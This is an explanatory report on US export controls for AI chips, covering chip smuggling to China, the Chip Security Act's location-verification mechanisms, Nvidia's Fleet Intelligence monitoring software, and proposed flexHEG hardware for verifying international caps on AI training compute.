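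The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China, Macau or the other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, and that an owner of chips may need a licence later if it starts serving such customers. Companies that already serve them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that the chips will be passed on. There is an exception for American companies in those countries.

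For the H100 or the H200, the threshold works out at

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ chips}$$

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, or about 32 million TPP, so a foreign data centre would now need a licence to host that run. But the rule limits how much computing a customer can use at once, not the total. At the same efficiency, 750 H800s could have trained V3 in about five months and stayed below the threshold. Models have grown since V3, however, and the largest would take years on that many chips.

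Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also covers computing used to train models for restricted companies, and that suppliers must ask who a data centre's customers are. A refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes an exemption for commercial recommender systems. A Chinese retailer can therefore use thousands of chips abroad to recommend products to shoppers, while a Chinese drug company would need a licence to train a large model on the same machines. The exemption makes sense if the goal is to slow the most capable general models, but the rule does not rank purposes by their usefulness to society.

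The legal basis for the rule is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate rented computing. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law, so a data-centre operator could argue in court that BIS is using a power Congress never gave it. BIS's best answer is that the rule sets conditions on American chips, which it plainly can license.

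### Two bills in the defence act

Congress has tried to take some of these decisions away from the president. Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, after Trump approved the H200. Under the draft described in Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025), Congress would review sales of any chip at least as good as the H20. In January, Mast's committee approved a version 42 to 2 despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

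As introduced, the bill gives Congress 30 days to block a licence by passing a joint resolution, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). This power is limited because the president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale he wanted. An outright ban is more effective, and the version that the committee approved would have banned sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). The minimum is now 18 months, and the bill also aims to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centres.

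Under the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines, the United States would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then apply its own controls to their companies if the talks failed. Eastland reports that negotiators softened a ban on servicing restricted machines already in China, so ASML and others would instead need permission. The Act could affect the jobs of people who do not vote in American elections, since ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

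Neither bill had become law by 4 December 2026. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December to include them in the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to be trackable. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, and Trump had to sign it. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so the two bills will probably become law unless someone removes them first, as happened to the GAIN AI Act in 2025.

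### The case for the controls

People defend the controls with two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first concerns military and police use. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) quoted Mast calling advanced AI chips the "cutting edge of warfare" and saying that Alibaba and Tencent were military companies. Chinese military tenders and the computing centre in Urumqi show that the concern is real. But a military unit that wants three A100s, or a police force that searches 100 million faces on a handful of cards, needs very few chips. Controls that slow the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips will rarely stop such buyers, who can also use older or smuggled ones. Alibaba and Tencent, which both reject the Pentagon's military-company label, also run shops, payments and messaging for hundreds of millions of civilians.

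The other argument, about the race to build the most capable AI, fits the controls much better. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Developing the most capable models takes very large numbers of advanced chips.
2. China cannot make enough of them, and will not be able to for some years.
3. Restricting sales therefore keeps Chinese developers behind American ones.
4. A lead is worth having, because the technology is dangerous and the country that leads can use it for defence or take more care over safety.

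In testimony to Mast's committee, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington research group, called China's shortage of advanced chips the "central bottleneck" that keeps it from overtaking the United States. Liang's complaint about the embargo supports the first and third premises. The fourth is the hardest to establish. American laboratories could use a lead to work on safety, but competition among them gives each a reason to use it to move faster. Chinese readers can also fairly ask why the same technology is safe in the hands of another country's army.

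### The case against

Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports the Chinese embassy's view that the United States is politicising trade and "hobbling Chinese companies". China also restricts foreign chips, and its export limits on rare earths put pressure on other countries' factories, so its appeal to free trade is unconvincing. The harm to Chinese civilians is a better objection. The rules depend mostly on where a company has its headquarters, and much less on what it wants to compute. A medical start-up in Shanghai loses access to the best chips because of what the police did in Xinjiang, and its own government has made the weaker ones harder to buy. Its founders had no say in either decision. A licence for verified civilian projects could reduce that harm, but it is difficult to check how a chip is used after it crosses the border, and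 a hospital's chips could run a different program the next day.

Critics in the United States argue that the controls help Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, writes in Townhall that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. He gives no source for the figures. He compares the chip bills to a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers began advertising satellites with no American parts, and Congress took nearly 15 years to undo the damage.

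The satellite case is a fair warning that laws can stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. It is a weaker guide to what will happen with chips, because European companies could already build good satellites in 1998, whereas Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's and the factories that make them cannot buy ASML's best machines. Beijing was also funding a domestic chip industry years before the 2022 controls, and its own limits on Nvidia chips sent buyers to Huawei in 2025 and 2026. The controls probably sped up Huawei's growth by guaranteeing it customers, but nobody can say by how much.

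The shipment figures can also support the case against selling. Huawei's leading accelerator in 2025, the 910C, is about four-fifths as fast as the H200 on 16-bit numbers. Even if all 572,000 chips had been that fast, their combined speed would have equaled that of about 450,000 H200s, half the number of chips that BIS approved in about the same length of time. Delivering all the approved chips would therefore have added far more computing power to China than Huawei did, even if Huawei had lost some sales as a result. Whether to sell depends on whether the computing power China gains now matters more than the domestic supplier it may have later. The MATCH Act is meant to avoid that choice by limiting Huawei's production as well. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances MATCH Act* (2026), Mast believes that without foreign machines China will probably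 be unable to make its own chips for years. If he is wrong, the law will give Chinese toolmakers the same guaranteed customers that Huawei has now.

Export controls may also make rivalry worse. A government that expects its rival to cut off its chip supply has more reason to race for independence and less reason to trust that rival in talks about the dangers of AI. The size of this effect is hard to judge because the United States and China were already rivals. Advocates of the controls reply that China will negotiate seriously about AI only when it cannot catch up.

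Mistakes in either direction would be difficult to correct. BIS was able to change its position on the H20 twice within four months because it was acting through letters to companies, whereas changing the AI Overwatch Act would take another act of Congress. Even if the rules change, the United States cannot take back an H200 already running in a Chinese data centre, and Nvidia may not win back a customer that has rewritten its software for Huawei.

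## Chips that report where they are: the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

An export licence names a buyer and a country, but BIS, the American export-licensing office, has few people to check that the chips stay there after they ship. Smugglers have used this gap to move restricted chips to China. In 2025 members of Congress proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require American AI chips sold abroad to have a way to verify roughly where they are. By December 2026 the bill was close to passing, and Nvidia had announced that it would require some foreign customers to use Nvidia's own tracking software.

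### How restricted chips reach China

Diversion usually starts with a legal sale. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group, describes the common route, in which a distributor or shell company in Malaysia or another third country lawfully imports the chips, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of GPUs or 10,000. The same article cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China within three months.

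*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on AI risks, cites an estimate that 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion were smuggled in 2024. That would be enough for 68 clusters the size of the one DeepSeek used to train V3. Smuggled chips can't be counted directly, however, and the Center for a New American Security, the think tank that produced the estimate, gave a range from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

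American prosecutors have brought several cases over the alleged diversion of chips to China. In March 2026 they indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, one of the largest server builders, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes defendants who allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels between machines. It also mentions a plot to send China 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 per chip, far above the usual price, so the 600 items were probably servers with eight chips each.

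*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped supply restricted chips to China. These are only allegations, but Jensen Huang's 2025 statement that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" was hard to defend even when he made it.

### Measuring distance with a clock

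Satellite navigation would not help much, because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre. Most supporters of the bill favour a method that times a chip's reply to a message, known as ping-based or delay-based location verification. It works like this:

1. A company or agency sets up a trusted computer, called a landmark server, at a known place such as Kuala Lumpur.
2. The server sends the chip a message containing a fresh random number and starts a clock.
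3. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker stored in it during manufacture, and sends it back. This kind of signed statement is called attestation.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows which chip replied.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space, and no message can go faster. It has to travel there and back, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip can be at most

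$$d_{\max} = \frac{200 \times t}{2} \text{ kilometres}$$

from the server. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip that replies that quickly cannot be in China. In Malaysia a crude measurement is enough. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out.

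The chip is nearly always closer than the calculated distance, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Every extra tenth of a millisecond adds 10 kilometres to the possible distance. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow one may have come from the building next door over a busy network. Using several servers helps narrow down the location, because the chip must be within the possible distance of each one.

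Georgetown University's CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which cites the website Tech Times. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects about 50 miles. By the formula, 20 miles requires a reply within about a third of a millisecond, and 50 miles requires one within 0.8 milliseconds, so both depend on a nearby server.

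IAPS estimates that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5–12.5 million a year, and that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. Even the higher annual total is a quarter of one per cent of the lower estimate of the value of chips smuggled in 2024. IAPS favours the idea, so its figures may be optimistic, but they would have to be hundreds of times too low before cost became a good objection. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 used servers rented from Google, so companies might not need to build many new ones.

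The more serious limits are that the method can't tell two data centres in the same city apart and can't show who is using a chip. A GPU in Malaysia looks the same whether its user is a local bank or a company in Beijing that rents it over the internet. BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026 covers that kind of rental, so the two measures complement each other. Voltgrid News also relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could fake a chip's location.

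A chip that does not reply creates more work for inspectors than one that replies from the wrong place. The silent chip may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken, switched off, or in a secure site with no internet connection. If 1% of a million supervised exported chips were silent on a given day, inspectors would have 10,000 cases to sort out.

### The H20 and the fear of back doors

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors, or hidden ways into a system, in its H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. Within a week Nvidia replied in a blog post that its chips had no back doors, kill switches or spyware, and argued that building them into GPUs would be a bad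 idea.

The dispute mixed up three functions that are technically quite different.

| Function | What someone could do with it | Where it appeared in American proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a location | Learn roughly where the chip is | Every version of the Chip Security Act |
| Disabling a chip remotely | Stop or slow the chip from a distance | An early plan by Representative Bill Foster; a study ordered in the bill's first text |
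| Reading a chip's work | See what models, data or calculations it is handling | A study of "workload verification" ordered in the bill's first text |

Timing a reply does only the first of these. The landmark server identifies which chip replied and measures how long it took, but it cannot monitor the chip's calculations or stop them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Transformer are right to insist on this distinction.

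But in May 2025 Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and stop them from starting up if they lacked the proper export licence. The bill that followed, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), required only location verification at first. It also told the Commerce Department to study ways of checking what chips were computing and of changing how illicitly acquired chips worked. That text gave Chinese officials good reason to ask about future chips, although the regulator published no evidence that the H20 had any such function.

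Nvidia's denial is believable, because customers around the world would abandon the company if anyone found a hidden kill switch. Outsiders can't fully verify the denial, since the H20 has tens of billions of transistors and much of its firmware is secret. It also covers only what the chips contained at the time. As with the mining limit, Nvidia's signature determines which firmware a chip will accept, so the company could add a function later through an update. Phone makers can do the same with most phones. A data-centre owner can refuse updates, but then goes without security fixes.

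The next draft of the bill, dated 29 August 2025, dropped both studies and added a clause about kill switches (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025). The timing suggests that objections had an effect, but American industry groups had also complained to Congress in July, so it isn't clear whose objections mattered.

### From the first text to the defence bill

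Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the bill in the Senate in May 2025, and eight representatives from both parties introduced it in the House on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to none, according to the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS*. Huizenga, a Michigan Republican and the bill's main sponsor in the House, offered a further version in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

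| Version | Deadline | What Commerce would have to require for exported AI chips | Stronger measures later |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 180 days | Location verification | Compulsory if Commerce judged them appropriate, within about three years |
| August 2025 draft | One year | A mechanism that permits location verification | Compulsory if Commerce identified any, within about four years |
| March 2026, approved in committee | One year | A mechanism that can show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden country, "to the maximum extent practicable" | Optional, within about four years |
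| June 2026 amendment | One year | The same kind of mechanism, but only as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it | Optional, within about four years |

From August 2025 the drafts listed several acceptable mechanisms. In the June version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), they are:

- regular inspections or inventories at the buyer's site;
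- regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that controls them or from another organisation that Commerce considers reliable;
- ping-based checks through a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware;
- anything else that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country.

Commerce could therefore carry out the Act without any chip reporting its location. The inspections and statements are partly meant for sites that keep their machines off the internet for security. Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies.

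The deadlines in the June version all run from the day the bill becomes law. If President Trump signed it in the last week of December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress a report on possible mechanisms by late July 2027, propose regulations by late September, and issue the final rule by the end of 2027. Commerce could waive the requirements if it found that they were an undue burden on American competitiveness and against national security, and that its other powers had not dealt adequately with foreign chips that escaped the rules. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

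The June text of the Act provides only that nothing in it "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require a kill switch, though supporters often say that the Act forbids kill switches. The same clause covers geofencing, which makes a chip stop working outside a permitted area, and location checks that would need changes to the hardware. Commerce could not claim that the Act obliged it to demand a kill switch, but the clause does not stop it from trying to require one under another law, and the text expressly preserves its other enforcement powers. The clause also does not stop a chipmaker from adding one voluntarily. An outright ban would have been easy to write and would have given foreign buyers much better assurance.

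According to *Tech* (2026), a newsletter item that Senator Jim Banks reposted in July, the leaders of the Senate defence bill put the Act into their main package of changes. Negotiators kept it in the final bill, but on 4 December 2026 it was still not law. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the Act and its two companion bills had changed very little. She describes a requirement for either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that the final version kept the choice of mechanisms.

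### Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, before the vote, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, free software it had introduced in 2025 and pitched mainly as a management tool. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), the software can show a customer all its GPUs around the world, monitor their condition, and confirm cryptographically that nobody has tampered with them.

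When Nvidia first described the service in December 2025, it said customers could choose whether to install a small program on their own machines. The program sends figures such as power use, how busy each chip is, memory traffic and errors to a dashboard that Nvidia hosts. Nvidia said the program could read these figures but could not change how a chip worked.

The new requirement gives the data an official use, since foreign neoclouds will use the software to confirm the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Accounts differ on who verifies the chips. Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles* describes customers verifying their own products, while TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* describes Nvidia verifying them during inspections. The difference affects whom a foreign company has to trust.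 Nvidia has not said whether BIS will receive data outside audits.

Power and activity figures can show when a customer is training a model and on how many chips, though not what the model is learning. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund itself argues that Nvidia already collects data more revealing than a chip's location. That is a fair reply to companies that accept such monitoring for their own convenience, but it is much less reassuring to a neocloud that must now send data to a supplier that also invests in AI laboratories.

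The requirement also weakens Nvidia's best answer to the Chinese regulator, its 2025 statement that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". Fleet Intelligence is still software, and anyone can inspect its code, which is a real safeguard. But a user who must run it to buy chips no longer controls it in the sense Nvidia implied.

It is too early to judge how well the system will catch smugglers. Nvidia has not given a start date, a list of covered chips or a penalty for customers who refuse. It says the software already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a figure that nobody outside the company has checked. That is about a seventh of the number that a one-gigawatt site could power. According to Tech Times, Nvidia supports the attestation that the location check relies on only for its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. That excludes the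 older H100s that vendors have sold openly in Shenzhen. Location verification was demonstrated on H100s, so the restriction may reflect Nvidia's priorities more than the limits of the chips. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025, it had joined other industry groups in asking Congress for a full technical review before any mandate.

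Foster says that Nvidia's staff told him privately that chip tracking is feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays his interview with *MIT Technology Review*, their reaction during technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, Nvidia did not comment, and Foster is a sponsor of the bill. But his account is consistent with a statement from Nvidia, quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, that software-based verification is "technically feasible to develop". Less than three weeks after the interview, Nvidia announced that it would require customers to use a version of this verification.

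Another objection was that designers need two to three years to make a major change to a chip. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, replies that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already inside its processors. The institute also funds Transformer's publisher. IAPS thinks the whole system could be ready in as little as six months.

Calling the method "infeasible" is therefore hard to defend, but "untested" is still accurate. A demonstration with cooperative owners does not show how the method would perform against people who stand to make millions by moving a shipment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls the industry's position a catch-22, because companies refuse to deploy the technology until somebody has proved it in worldwide deployment. Commerce could get around this by starting with a trial in a few countries, which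 the June text would allow.

### What foreign buyers would get in return

The bill's sponsors mostly cite military rivalry with China. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Brian Mast says the United States needs confidence that its exports do not end up with the Chinese military. Dorsey (2026) makes a similar case in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and complains that the country has no idea where its most important chips go. As with the other export controls, this argument works better for large clusters than for small military orders, which are also easier to hide.

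Another argument for tracking is aimed at foreign buyers. If the United States cannot tell where its chips go, it must either refuse to sell to whole regions or accept that some chips will reach China. Tracking would let it sell more to countries such as Malaysia while still detecting diversion. Honest buyers would accept a small intrusion in exchange for better access.

So far buyers have faced the restrictions but have not gained the better access. BIS's November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The June text of the Act requires Commerce to recommend ways to relax the controls for chips with tracking, but not to relax them.

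Richard Rudometkin, whose Illinois company supplies Nvidia systems to customers in Malaysia, told Martin that he understood the purpose of the rules. But he said customers who had passed every background check now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance", and he worried about "vilifying an entire region". He would happily install Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval. Many buyers will probably do the same because Nvidia's chips are still much better than the alternatives, but their willingness to put up with the system doesn't mean they trust it.

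The rules also treat American and foreign owners unequally. The Act would not apply to chips inside the United States, and Nvidia's requirement leaves out American neoclouds. An American company with data centres abroad could satisfy the Act by certifying its own chips, while a Malaysian one would first need Commerce to declare it reliable. A practical reason for this is that American courts can punish an American company that lies. But a data-centre owner in Kuala Lumpur cannot vote in the United States, and the June text gives foreign governments little more than a promise of flexibility where their privacy or data laws conflict with the rules.

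Buyers who lose trust in American chips may turn to Huawei or other Chinese makers. This is a real long-term risk, but it is easy to exaggerate, because Chinese makers cannot yet meet demand at home and buyers who worry about Washington knowing where their chips are may worry about Beijing too. A better test of the risk will be whether governments with a choice of suppliers start writing objections to tracking into their contracts.

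### Is it too weak?

Other critics think the Act requires too little. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a LessWrong post by a writer who claims no legal expertise, compares the May 2025 and March 2026 texts. The drafts confirm that the main deadline grew from 180 days to a year, and that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until four years after the Act passes, if at all. Rehman also objects that the inspections need only be "periodic", so a dishonest owner could prepare for them, and notes that nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice. The allegation about dummy servers in a warehouse lends this objection some support.

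The text became softer again between March and June. The March version required the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be. The June version let Commerce leave that duty out. This is a significant loss, because a system that detects missing chips is useful only if somebody has to report them. Supporters can reply that Commerce would probably include the duty anyway, and that passing a modest law is better than failing to pass a strict one.

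In 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that location checks only make sense while the American government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that it might soon stop caring. Since then Trump has approved sales of the H200 to China, but Congress has moved towards tighter limits, and the newer Blackwell chips that are worth smuggling are still banned. If a later president allowed Blackwell sales too, there would be little smuggling left for the checks to detect.

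Rehman's last complaint is that both the first text and the June version allow Commerce to keep a record of every exported AI chip, with its location and current user, but don't require it to. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report, but if Commerce kept this record, it would permanently hold a great deal of that data. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, because it would help to enforce the export rules now and could later help to verify an international treaty on AI. Other governments might be willing to join such a register if they could see it too, but under the Act it would belong to the United States alone. It would show American officials how much computing power every other country had bought from American companies.

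## Proposed chips that would enforce agreed limits on AI

A register that only American officials could read would not help two rival governments that wanted to limit AI together. Each would need to know that the other was keeping its promise, but neither would want to reveal its models, data or methods. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) proposes building a neutral checker, called a flexHEG, into the hardware. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, commissioned the work. The lead author, James Petrie, also defends location checks. The proposal is meant for a future in which major governments think AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology. The researchers consider a worldwide agreement very unlikely unless governments hold that view.

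### What the device contains

A flexHEG is an AI chip with a sealed enclosure, a second processor and, if someone wants them, rules.

The enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and the second processor. If sensors detect an attempt to open it, the device wipes its secrets, including the private key it uses to sign statements. An optional setting would also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues want this circuit to work on its own, so that nobody can set it off remotely.

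The second processor, called the guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and everything outside it. It could read, encrypt and sign all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip. Guarantee processors could also identify one another and combine their records, so thousands of them could produce a single statement about a training run. The design would be open source so that anyone could inspect it.

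The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware. Petrie and colleagues describe several ways to set them up, which differ mainly in who is in control.

| Setting | Who controls it | What the chip does |
|---|---|---|
| Verification only | The owner chooses what to prove, though a government may demand proof | Signs statements about its work and blocks nothing |
| Binding commitment | The owner, who then cannot withdraw for a fixed period | Refuses work that breaks the commitment |
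| Ruleset | Whoever signs the updates, from the owner to a large group of states | Refuses work that breaks the rules |
| Operating licence | An authority that issues temporary permits | Stops, or falls back to basic uses, when the permit runs out |

A licence has to expire by itself because an owner could block any signal telling the chip to stop. It can also set an allowance of operations that the chip uses up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review by a computer scientist at the University of Chester, describes an earlier design by Petrie that would scatter about 10,000 tiny meters across a chip. Each would take up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. In a version from the research institute RAND, a chip with an expired licence would run at 1% of its normal speed. Intel already sells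 processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

### Capping a training run at 10²⁶ operations

Suppose two states agree that neither will use more than 10²⁶ operations to train one model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls that number an emerging standard for extra scrutiny. If an H100 reaches 40% of its peak of 990 trillion operations per second, and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the developer needs

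$$\frac{10^{26}}{990 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4 \times 8.64 \times 10^{6}} \approx 29{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

That is about 14 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. But a site with 700,000 chips of the same speed could finish the run in about four days, so a yearly inspection would not be enough.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by RAND researchers, divides verification into two tasks: confirming that the work each state declares follows the rules, and confirming that nobody is doing undeclared work. With flexHEGs, the process could go as follows.

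1. The states define what they are counting. The calculation above assumes 16-bit numbers, but an H100 works faster on 8-bit ones, so the agreement must say whether it counts both alike. It must also say whether further training of a finished model adds to the total.
2. Each state declares its data centres. Inspectors from the other side count the chips and examine the enclosures, and a shared register lists new chips as they leave the factory.
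3. Both states sign the firmware that contains the cap, and the devices accept no change without both signatures.
4. Training begins. Thousands of chips calculate small corrections to the model's weights and pass partial results to one another. Each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to every partial result, stating how many operations went into it.
5. The processors add up the receipts, tracing them back to the random numbers the model started from. The receipts must record where each operation took place, or the devices would count shared work twice.
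6. The devices sign one statement, that the model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The other state can check the signature without learning the exact total, the model's design or its data. If the states chose enforcement, the chips would also refuse any operation that took the total past the cap.
7. The developer accounts for its other chips, by showing that they were idle or doing something else and that too little capacity was left for a secret run. Researchers call this compute accounting.
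8. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers look for data centres that nobody declared.

Compute accounting is hard because its result depends on how efficiently a cheater could use the chips. A secret 100-day run would need 29,000 unexplained chips at 40% of peak speed, but only about 19,500 at 60%. A cautious inspector would assume the higher efficiency and demand an explanation for many more of a country's chips. Baker and colleagues list the best achievable efficiency as an open research problem. The accounting also has to continue for years, since 10,000 unexplained chips could finish the same run in less than ten months.

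Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest ways to make verification easier. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. Or they could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and a connection to the outside that is fast enough to send answers to users but too slow to exchange the data that training needs. The second idea would be cheap, but it would work only while training needs fast links. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights on chips spread across continents, at ordinary internet speeds, though nobody knows whether this can work for the largest models.

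Even a perfect count of operations would not show that a model was safe. Like the chips in Urumqi, the guarantee processor can't detect what a program is for, such as whether someone using a model to find weaknesses in software wants to repair or exploit them. Developers could also improve a model on other hardware after training. Petrie and colleagues think this would probably help no more than training with ten times as much computing, and they recommend setting the limits somewhat low to allow for it. A state that wanted to be sure of preventing anything as capable as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations might then cap runs at 10²⁵. A run of that size takes about 2,900 chips, so the rule would affect many more organisations than a cap of 10²⁶.

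Petrie and colleagues use a simple model to work out when a state would keep its promise. They find the agreement stable if a cheat would have at most a 75% chance of winning the race that followed, if both sides put the chance of catastrophe in such a race at 10% or more, and if winning would be no more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement. A rough calculation shows how these numbers fit together. If the agreement is worth 1, winning 1.5, and losing or catastrophe nothing, a cheat can expect

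$$0.9 \times 0.75 \times 1.5 \approx 1.01$$

which is almost exactly what it would get by keeping the agreement. If faster detection cut the chance of winning to 60%, the result would fall to 0.81. Even a government that put the risk of catastrophe at only 2% would then expect 0.88 from cheating. Fast detection could therefore hold together an agreement between governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is. The weak point is the value of winning, which nobody can measure and which an ambitious leader may put far above 1.5.

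### How much of this exists

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". He rates visits to data centres "currently deployable". On-chip metering and flexHEGs are on the third step, "requires R&D", which covers plausible ideas with no working prototype. He considers it "speculative" to require several governments to sign for a training run before it can start. In April 2026 he wrote that nobody had made the flexHEG or Petrie's earlier design in silicon, or tested either one against physical attack. The ratings are his own reading of published work, and he notes that companies or intelligence agencies may secretly be further along.

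Some of the parts these chips would need already exist. The H100 has the secret key and signed statements that location checks rely on, and it runs only signed firmware. According to Petrie and colleagues, engineers have also used security features already on the market to test a model without showing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. But chipmakers designed these features to give cloud customers privacy from one another, not to stop a government that owns the chip from deceiving an inspector. Ansari notes that the H100's version of these features did not cover work spread over many chips, which is how developers train large models.

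The hardest problem is keeping the device's key secret for years while the device is in the possession of its owner, possibly a state with excellent laboratories. Anyone who extracted the key could sign false receipts. The states must also trust the factory, since a flaw hidden during manufacture could affect every chip. The guarantee processor may also slow the chip, because it would have to keep up with the chip's traffic with its neighbours, which can reach 900 billion bytes per second on an H100. Ansari found no published estimate of the slowdown. A cheaper option would be to adapt the performance counters that chips already have, like the ones OpenAI's models left out of their small processors, but engineers built those counters for debugging and software can easily access them.

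Ansari argues that governments should not wait for a tamper-proof device. He thinks AI chips need seals and records that make cheating visible, like those nuclear inspectors rely on. A state might break into one device in a laboratory, but breaking into thousands without leaving a trace would be far harder. This standard is sensible for a cap that takes 29,000 chips to exceed, but it would be less reassuring if developers learned to train dangerous models on a few hundred.

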